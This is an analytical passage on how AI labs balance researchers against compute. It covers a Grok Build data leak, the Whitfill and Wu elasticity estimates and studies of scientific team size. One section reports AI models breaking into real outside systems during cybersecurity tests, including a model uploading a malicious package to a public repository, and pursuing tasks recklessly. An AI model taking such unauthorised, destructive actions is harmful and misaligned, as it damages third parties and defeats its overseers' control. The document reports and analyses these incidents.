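Another is a data leak in November 2026 from Grok Build, a tool for making apps. By default, anyone with an app's web address could open it. The addresses were easy to collect from public internet records, so strangers could read thousands of apps without a password, according to Webtekno's *Elon Musk'ın Yapay Zekâsı Kendi Şirketini de Yaktı*. The apps contained intensive-care patients' laboratory results, the passwords of 18 managers at one company, and SpaceXSI's own confidential sales plans. Too little checking might explain the leak, but a dislike of content restrictions doesn't, because no leader would choose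 to publish such information. The fault may not have come from xAI's original team, because Grok Build is partly the former Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

Thin staffing therefore seems a good explanation for the review failures but a weaker one for the images, which resulted more from what xAI's leaders wanted.

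### Break-ins during tests at other labs

Large safety staffs did not prevent serious failures elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Major incidents of all kinds rose 40% in a year at Meta, which has far more staff than xAI.

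Counting incidents is a poor way to compare these companies, because a lab that tests more finds more incidents. Suppose one lab has 10 serious failures and discovers eight, while another has 20 and discovers four. The second lab would appear safer despite having twice as many failures. A lab that never tested its models' hacking abilities would have no break-ins during tests to report, and might learn what its models could do only after releasing them.

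Outsiders found several of Grok's failures. Users spotted the February prompt, and a security company, Claroc, discovered the Grok Build leak. X's own staff detected the danger months before the image scandal, but managers did not act. At Anthropic, British government testers reported a further case that the company had not caught itself.

The companies' explanations differed more. In May 2025, xAI admitted within about a day that somebody had bypassed its review, but said little about how. Anthropic published an assessment concluding that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic chose what to include, but other researchers can at least dispute its reasoning.

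xAI could also correct problems quickly when it wanted to. After Claroc reported the Grok Build leak on November 8, SpaceXSI closed 24 apps made by staff at SpaceXSI and X within hours. It left its customers' data exposed for days and did not answer outside warnings during that time. Closing the staff apps shows that somebody had read the report and knew how to stop the leak, so a shortage of people is not a convincing excuse for the delay. OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was more open, because it let METR investigate.

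Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 with safety upgrades, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over the images, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If the case makes those warnings public, it may become clear whether they got lost between teams or reached someone who decided to go ahead anyway.

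## Can compute replace researchers? An estimate from four labs

None of the labs described so far changed only the number of its researchers, so we can't tell from their records how far compute makes up for having fewer people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research compute can replace researchers, using wages, chip prices, staff numbers and compute at four labs.

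They mainly wanted to know whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. Their estimate also matters to any lab deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on people or compute.

### The formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily a lab can make up for having less compute by using more researchers, or the reverse. When σ is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, much as a taxi company gains nothing from an extra driver without a car. Substitution gets easier as σ rises, and economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

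Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is researchers' work, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The total research input, F, is the weighted average of K^ρ and L^ρ, raised to the power 1/ρ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is zero, F is the smaller of K and L. Doubling both inputs always doubles F.

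In the model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on research input, F, raised to a power of at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The rate also depends on how good the algorithms already are, since the easiest improvements may be gone.

### A lab that cuts nine-tenths of its staff

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weights, and each counts as 1 at the start. The lab then dismisses nine-tenths of its researchers and keeps all its chips. If σ is 2.58, one of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates, ρ is about 0.61. The researcher term falls to 0.1^0.61, or 0.24, while the compute term stays at 1, so their average is 0.62. Raising 0.62 to the power 1/ρ gives 0.46, so the lab keeps 46% of its research input. It would keep 32% if σ were 1 and 10% if σ were zero.

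To get back to its old level with a tenth of the staff, the lab would need 2.5 times as much compute if σ is 2.58, and ten times as much if σ is 1. If σ is zero, no amount of compute would be enough.

Removing people never helps in this model. Even if compute were a perfect substitute for researchers, the lab would keep only 55% of its research input. Duplicated work makes the loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain. For example, if progress depends on the square root of research input, cutting that input to 46% of its old level slows progress to 68% of its old rate.

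Giving compute and staff equal weights may exaggerate the loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a lab divides its budget optimally, each input's weight matches its share of spending. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, which would give compute a weight of about three quarters. With that weight, the lab in the example would keep 71% of its research input at an elasticity of 2.58 and 56% at 1. Compute has had an unusually large weight in AI for some time. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 image-recognition models and estimated that deep learning research was about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering generally.

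The case for small teams therefore has to depend on factors the formula leaves out, such as the effort of coordinating people and differences in researchers' ability, or on what the lab does with the money it saves. In the table, the weights are equal again, and the lab has $50 million for staff and $50 million for compute.

| What the lab does | Research input, σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
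| Dismisses nine-tenths of an equally able staff and saves the money | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| Does the same but spends the $45m on chips | 79% | 44% | 10% |
| Keeps the best tenth, who did half the work for a tenth of the pay, and spends the $45m on chips | 111% | 97% | 50% |
| Keeps the best tenth, who did half the work for half the pay, and spends the $25m saved on chips | 95% | 87% | 50% |

Moving money to chips does not help by itself, because this lab had already divided its budget in the best way. It would help a lab that had hired too many people for its chips. The small team does better only in the third row, where compute is a good substitute for people and the best researchers earn far less than their work is worth. The gain disappears once their pay rises to match the value of their work, which may already have happened at Meta.

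With equal weights, the first row also describes a team that keeps all its people but has only a tenth of the compute it needs. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have been in that position. If its work required experiments on large models, the elasticity was probably low, and hiring more safety researchers would have achieved little without more chips.

The formula is less useful for judging other safety work because its output is better algorithms. Under the formula, a lab could raise its research input by dismissing everyone who tests models before release, if it bought enough chips with the savings.

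### How Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity

Nobody has run an experiment in which a frontier lab dismisses nine-tenths of its staff. Whitfill and Wu instead looked at how labs responded to prices. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of people and compute, the formula implies this relationship:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, a lab should use about six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to compute prices, and if σ is zero, its compute per researcher should stay the same.

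The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They include only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, and 11 are from DeepMind. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the rental cost of the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for how many operations a dollar bought.

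The first version of the model uses raw compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, so the estimate is clearly above 1 on these data.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute needed to train its largest models. The same amount of compute therefore allows fewer experiments as models get bigger. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

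The two versions lead to opposite interpretations of the same spending. Suppose that over some period the price of an operation halves, wages rise by half, and the largest training runs become four times as large. Relative to wages, the price of compute has fallen by two thirds, but the cost of a full-scale experiment has risen by a third. If labs meanwhile spend a growing share of their budgets on compute, then under the first version they switched to the cheaper input, while under the second they spent more on an input that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

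### How far to trust the two estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

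Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value for that period could easily be below 1 too. Whether σ is below 1 matters a lot for their original question. If it is, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips eventually run out of useful experiments, and their progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The value of σ matters less for team size, because the lab in the equal-weights example loses heavily either way, keeping 29% of its research input at 0.89 and 46% at 2.58.

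The data have more serious problems. PitchBook's headcounts don't separate researchers from staff in sales, product or operations. This doesn't matter if researchers are a constant share of staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic both became large consumer or business software companies during the period. If a lab's compute grows tenfold while its staff grows fourfold and its research staff doubles, compute per employee rises 2.5-fold and compute per researcher rises fivefold.

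The figures for research compute are even weaker. Labs don't publish them, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of the compute used to train a lab's models. They took the ratio from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to all four labs in every year. The 2.58 is therefore an estimate of how *training* compute per employee changed with prices.

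The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute nearly invalidates the second version, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The left side of the equation becomes training compute divided by three and by headcount, while the right side also includes training compute as a separate term. Subtracting training compute from both sides leaves only headcount on the left, so the regression measures whether labs with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were relatively high. In the data they hardly did, but this result is about hiring and gives no information about experiments. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, partly because training compute is on both sides.

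Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. They also argue against the first estimate. Adding training compute to the equation changed it completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research to training compute, one third, was probably far too low. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If so, OpenAI's ratio was nine, which is 27 times as high. The two sources may separate research from training differently. Epoch AI's figures imply ratios of about 3.4 for MiniMax and 7.1 for Z.ai.

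If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute is wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant changes and neither elasticity is affected. But a change in the ratio over time could bias both. If OpenAI's research compute grew from a third of its training compute in 2016 to nine times as much in 2024, the data understate the growth in compute per researcher by a factor of 27. Nobody outside the labs knows whether the ratio changed in this way.

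The method also assumes that labs choose their mix of people and compute according to prices, and that they can buy what they want. But OpenAI built GPT-3 because Sutskever and others believed in scaling, and would probably have done so even if wages had been lower. Export bans kept DeepSeek from buying all the chips it wanted. Whitfill and Wu accept that much of the variation in their data comes from labs scaling up over time. A related problem is that something like better research tools could raise both pay and compute use. They tried to deal with this by using only the part of the wage differences that followed local wages. The estimates barely changed, but this doesn't remove the effect of a general belief in scaling.

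### Do experiments have to be large?

Which of the two versions is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-scale run, and the amount of compute a full-scale run needs hardly matters. If small tests are misleading, the second version is more accurate, even though Whitfill and Wu could not measure it properly.

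*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Some evidence suggests that real improvements follow this pattern. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 each year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over three years, those rates compound to factors of about 3.4 and 16.

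Davidson thinks this is only a small obstacle to AI speeding up its own development, because he guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, at roughly the scale they are then using. The implication is more favourable for a small team. If the best ideas show their value only in large runs, twenty people who each have enough compute for such a run may find things that 200 people with a tenth as much each would miss. But that would be an argument for concentrating compute on fewer projects, which a lab can do without dismissing anyone.

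### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in models' capabilities more than additional compute had. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Both added that compute was still very important for AI research.

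Kaplan's evidence includes a comparison of pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) with scores on a capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for much of the difference. It also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of ideas.

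Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations is for training a released model. It excludes the experiments that researchers run to find better algorithms, so it doesn't show that good researchers matter more than chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026, enough for over 40 such runs, but it released far fewer models than that. So most of the money presumably went on experiments, AI agents working for Anthropic's staff, and unreleased models.

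This makes Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third look implausible for Anthropic in 2026. It also means more research compute could have produced much of the algorithmic progress Kaplan described, even while final training runs stayed fairly small. Anthropic has not published enough to show how much of that progress came from more compute, more researchers or better ideas.

### Economic models from 2025 and 2026

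Later economic models treat the relationship between compute and researchers very differently. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. They study the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under their assumptions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. This would make chips the main constraint on a lab of any size. But the result is not independent evidence that compute drives algorithmic progress, because they assume that it does.

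Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of the elasticity inconclusive. They model when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. For that to happen, they calculate, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. When Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, Claude models had gained 16 points since coding agents first appeared. That is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers were probably overestimating. Cunningham and colleagues add that the productivity gain per point seems to be rising. It could also fall if more capable AI proposed more experiments than a lab had the compute to run.

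Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding researchers together. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this absurd. The objection is close to the labs' own argument for talent density. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do. The tasks it can't do hold back the rest, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.61. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability.

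The 0.61 comes from an earlier model of the wider economy, not from data on AI labs. Knowing it exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome. This model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out the compute used for experiments. It can therefore support the idea that one exceptional person is worth more than many ordinary ones, but not that such a person needs thousands of chips.

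A month later, Tadepalli included experiments again, in a dispute over why research at Anthropic had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share was under half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas, and part of the acceleration is then due to those chips.

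The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This has an elasticity of 1. If effective labour and R&D compute both quadruple, progress quadruples, but quadrupling labour alone would multiply it by only 2.1. By the same formula, a lab that cut nine-tenths of its staff and kept its chips would make 28% as much progress. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

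Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

### Measuring it directly

A lab could learn far more by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Random assignment matters because labs normally give the most chips to the people and projects they believe in. OpenAI's big bets, for example, may do better than its other projects because they have more compute, or because its leaders chose well. The experiment would be expensive because some promising projects would get too few chips. Replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents would make it cheaper.

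The paper's cheapest suggestion is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. It reports no survey results. With equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling compute alone raises research input by 47% if σ is 2.58, by 41% if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero. Managers' answers could therefore show whether their teams need researchers and compute in fixed proportions, but they could hardly distinguish a σ of 1 from 2.58, because hardly anyone could tell a 41% improvement from a 47% one.

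Asking managers about ten times the compute would distinguish better between the possible elasticities, because research input would rise to 4.6 times its old level if the elasticity were 2.58 and to 3.2 times if it were 1. Managers would find that question harder to answer from experience, unless they had recently moved from a university or a small company to a frontier lab.

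## What studies of scientific teams and research funding found

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations of AI labs, while researchers who study science as a whole can compare tens of millions of papers and thousands of grants. This larger body of evidence applies better to ordinary science than to frontier AI, where one experiment may need thousands of chips and the lab may never publish the result.

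### Small teams and disruptive papers

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams more often disrupt a field, drawing attention away from earlier work, while large teams develop ideas that are already popular. The 2019 version in *Nature* covered 65 million items, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

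They measured this with the disruption index, which uses citations. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite it alone. If it extends that work, they should cite both. The formula is:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 (purely developing) to 1 (purely disruptive).

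Suppose paper P cites one older paper, Q. Five later papers cite only P, two cite both, and three cite only Q. P's score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3.

As teams grew from one person to 50, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. They also drew on older and less popular work, and usually waited longer for recognition.

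Subject matter explains some of this, since a huge experiment needs a larger team than a review article. But nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for topic. Team size wasn't randomly assigned, though, so scientists may have saved their strangest ideas for papers they wrote alone.

Two details make the finding hard to apply to AI labs. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing. Those fields publish mostly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it was paid to carry out. Meta's TBD Lab may have faced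 similar pressure despite its small size, because it had to justify an investment of more than $100 billion.

### How citation habits distort the index

The same paper can get very different scores depending on its list of references. In the second row below, P also cites a famous paper. One of the five later papers that had counted as citing only P also cites the famous paper, and so do ten papers that don't cite P. In the third row, the database has lost P's references.

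| What the database records | Cite only P | Cite P and a reference | Cite only a reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P cites Q | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| P cites Q and a famous paper | 4 | 3 | 13 | 0.05 |
| P cites nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Longer reference lists therefore tend to lower the disruption score, and large teams cite more. Both lists and teams have also grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that articles in *Nature*, for example, averaged seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They tested the effect of longer lists on articles in *PNAS*, which for some years published both a standard format and a longer online one. The longer articles had more references and scored lower, though the two kinds were otherwise nearly indistinguishable.

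After controlling for such habits, Petersen and colleagues found that team size made very little difference across 7.8 million articles, and that the effect turned positive at eight authors. They also objected that Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

Missing references also caused a separate dispute about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked a random sample of papers that had the maximum disruptiveness score and no recorded references, and found that 93% of them did have references. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), who had reported the decline, replied that it remained large even in their critics' statistical model. According to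 INSEAD, Park's business school, *Nature* published both sides in August 2026. The same error could make small teams look more disruptive if databases lose more references from older papers, which tend to have fewer authors.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out why studies of team size disagreed. They took 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, and analysed them in 320 ways. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 of the analyses and significantly less so in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 analyses they considered most defensible, all of which compared papers by the same author and controlled for citations. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of these, and large teams in none.

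But going from two authors to seven lowered the score by only about 5% of a standard deviation on average. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was six times as large, at 30% of a standard deviation. If the index measures anything useful, a lab that wants unusual ideas should care much more about whom it hires than about whether its teams have two people or seven. This gives some support to the labs' belief in talent density, but not to their belief in small teams.

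### The dispute of October 2026

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the original finding is largely an artefact. Using a database of about 60 million publications, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists for every team size had about the same mix of lengths as those of lone authors. Average disruption then rose with team size.

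They also designed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The new index rose from 0.19 for lone authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on six lists of celebrated work, including papers that won Nobel and Turing prizes. Given one celebrated paper and one ordinary one, the new index ranked the celebrated paper higher at least 94% of the time on every list, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

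Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had led the original study. Their main example is a 1995 paper that reported Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of matter, in sodium, just after another group had achieved it with rubidium. The work later earned a Nobel prize. The paper scores +0.61 on the new index but −0.55 on the old one, and the negative score fits work that confirmed and extended a discovery.

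If 1,000 later papers cite a study and one of its references has only 100 citations, at most 100 papers can cite both. The study's score against that reference therefore can't fall below (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8, however closely the two are related. Lin and colleagues argue that a long list of little-cited references pushes a study's average score towards 1, which would favour large teams. They also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that papers by teams were still more likely than those by lone authors to be among the most developing 5%.

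Both sides are partly right. Comparisons with prizes can show that an index identifies important papers, but not that it distinguishes papers that replace an idea from papers that extend one. Lin and colleagues' last result concerns the extreme 5%, so it doesn't show what happens on average. Neither the claim that small teams disrupt nor its opposite is now a good basis for deciding how many people a lab should employ.

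### Author counts and AI labs

A team that AI labs call small would count as large in these studies. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* counts teams of three people or fewer as small. Leibel and Bornmann's largest team had 15 authors, and Huang and Xie put every team of ten or more in one group. That group would include GPT-3's 31 authors, the hundred or so people in TBD Lab and a team of 5,000. If Leibel and Bornmann's average estimate applied to much larger teams, growing from 50 people to 500 would lower disruption by about four standard deviations. A drop that large is hard to believe, and mostly shows that their estimate shouldn't be extended that far.

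The number of authors on a model report is also a poor measure of how many people directed the research. DeepSeek has credited hundreds of people, but only 31 are on all its main papers. By this measure, a lab would appear to grow if it started crediting the staff who prepare its data, and a lab that published nothing, like Safe Superintelligence, would appear to have no team.

Even a good index that gives each paper a single score can't show how the work was done. A score for the paper on DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, wouldn't distinguish the contribution of the researcher who had the idea from that of the team that developed it.

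Safety testing is mostly developing work in this sense, because it checks known dangers and finds the limits of existing methods. A lab that chose its team sizes to maximise disruption could easily undervalue this work.

### Flat teams and hierarchical teams

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied how teams divide their work, using 89,575 statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which authors reported what each of them did. They grouped the 25 most common activities by which ones the same people tended to do. People who conceived and designed the research also tended to supervise, interpret and write, so they counted these people as leaders. Others gave direct support, such as collecting and analysing data, or indirect support, such as commenting and editing.

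A team's L-ratio is the share of its authors who led. If three of ten authors led, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 1 means the team is flat, and a low ratio means it is hierarchical.

Most papers have no such statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise leaders from other signs, including their career histories, and applied it to 16.4 million papers. When they tested it on papers with statements, about 79% of the authors it labelled as leaders were leaders. Its predicted L-ratios correlated at 0.66 with the real ones, so they accounted for about 44% of the variation. One of the signs that distinguish leaders is their place in the author list, but *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of East Asian teams, warns that author order may not reflect real contributions because customs differ between disciplines.

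Flat teams were more likely than hierarchical teams to combine topics that rarely appear together, and less likely to develop existing ideas. In hierarchical teams, leaders published more and supporting members published less. Hierarchical teams' papers got more citations in their first ten years, while flat teams' papers had more influence after twenty years. These patterns held when the same person moved between teams, with controls for team size and career age.

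Xu and colleagues accept that the causes are unclear. An unusual project may need several people to shape it, so the idea could lead to a flat team rather than result from one. Their finding about developing existing ideas also relies on the disputed disruption index, though their finding about unusual combinations doesn't.

*Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) studied computer science teams, using the length of authors' careers as a sign of their power. The relation between hierarchy and citations was curved. Among more senior teams, those with little hierarchy had more impact than those with a lot. These teams are closer to what frontier labs are trying to build, but career length is only a rough sign of who makes the decisions.

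A flat organisation doesn't necessarily have flat teams. If 100 researchers report directly to one person, who chooses the experiments with four colleagues, the organisation has hardly any management layers but an L-ratio of only 0.05. A company with three layers could have a much higher ratio if most of its researchers designed their own experiments. DeepSeek seems to be flat in both senses, at least by Liang's description. TBD Lab has few layers, but outsiders don't know how many of its members decide what to try.

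Labs may also value quick results more than scientists do. A model may lead for only a few months, so influence after twenty years won't help sell it. The findings therefore fit a company that manages its flagship model centrally and leaves a flatter group to work on what comes next. Saerom Lee's study of video game companies found a similar trade-off between creative and commercial success.

### Giving more money to fewer scientists

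Giving a few researchers most of a lab's chips resembles giving a few scientists most of a country's research money. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject, of which 24 had data on both funding and results. In 17 of the 19 that examined grant size, larger grants were associated with worse results, no clear improvement, or improvements that shrank above a certain size. The other two found benefits but did not test whether they shrank at larger grant sizes.

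The funding level at which returns fell varied widely between studies. One study of 2,938 American grants in basic medical science found only modest gains once a lab had about $250,000–300,000, and a decline above about $750,000. Another, of 1,755 mental health grants, put that level at about $4.5 million.

The evidence is less uniform than the count of 17 makes it look. One of those studies compared two groups of heart research grants, with medians of $1.87 million and $1.03 million, and found similar citation impact per million dollars, which looks more like constant returns than diminishing ones. Almost all of the 24 studies were observational, and most measured success by counting papers or citations. The wider literature is mainly North American and leans heavily towards biomedicine.

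Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread money across labs. If a lab's output grows with the square root of its funding, one lab with $4 million produces 2 units, while four labs with $1 million each produce 4 in total. But if an experiment costs $3 million and a partial experiment is useless, only the lab with $4 million gets a result.

Spreading chips widely would make sense for small AI experiments, like most of those the Tülu 3 team ran, but not for a training run like GPT-3's.

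Concentrating resources also requires someone who can pick the right projects. Aagaard and colleagues report arguments that reviewers tend to reward past success and often miss the most promising work, so it is safer to back many different approaches. AI lab leaders can at least run small tests before committing thousands of chips. Such tests help less with methods for controlling future models, which nobody can yet test properly, so backing many approaches seems especially sensible there.

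### What the extra money buys

A larger grant in biology usually pays for more people. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, studied payroll and purchasing records from research projects on 72 American campuses. Employee costs made up 68% of direct spending and about three quarters of any increase. At MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, staff costs made up about a quarter of the combined spending on staff and R&D compute.

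The grant studies mostly compare small teams with large ones, while raising compute per researcher means giving the same people more equipment. Diminishing returns to grants may partly be diminishing returns to team size, which would support the labs' case for staying small. Times Higher Education's *Chasing big bang for bucks might be poor use of cash* describes a study of nearly 400 British biologists who led research groups. Larger groups published more, with a correlation of 0.43, but the gains shrank as groups grew. R&D World reports that another study found returns falling once a researcher had the equivalent of about three standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. That study suggested that large, inefficient teams could be the reason.

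The NIH has cited such studies in proposing to limit the number of grants per researcher. Only 10.7% of its lead researchers held three or more grants in 2025. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* supports the NIH's aims, which include testing more ideas, but questions whether a limit is the best way to achieve them and argues that the studies have weaknesses.

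A few studies have tried to isolate the effect of money. Sattari and colleagues compared each lab with itself before and after its funding changed, and found about 0.8 more papers for every additional $100,000. Without that comparison, a lab's papers were strongly related to the funding it received afterwards, because successful labs tend to attract more money. Successful teams inside AI labs probably get more chips in the same way.

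Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied the effects of a multi-billion-dollar change in the NIH's budget that individual scientists had not caused, and found that more money led to 14% fewer papers. Lerchenmueller argues that larger investments can push scientists towards safer, more average projects. A former xAI employee complained of similar caution at a lab with plenty of chips.

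The two results are hard to compare because Sattari and colleagues counted papers by everyone a lab employed and tracked changes in each lab's funding. Neither study tested what happens when a funder takes a fixed sum from many scientists and gives it to a few, which is closer to the choice a lab faces when it allocates chips.

### Studies of access to chips

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many uses. They also surveyed 229 first authors. Papers whose research used more compute tended to get more citations.

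*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the chips reported in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers that used more chips tended to receive more citations and were more likely to win awards, but total computing capability explained little of the difference in influence between papers. Many papers did not report their chips.

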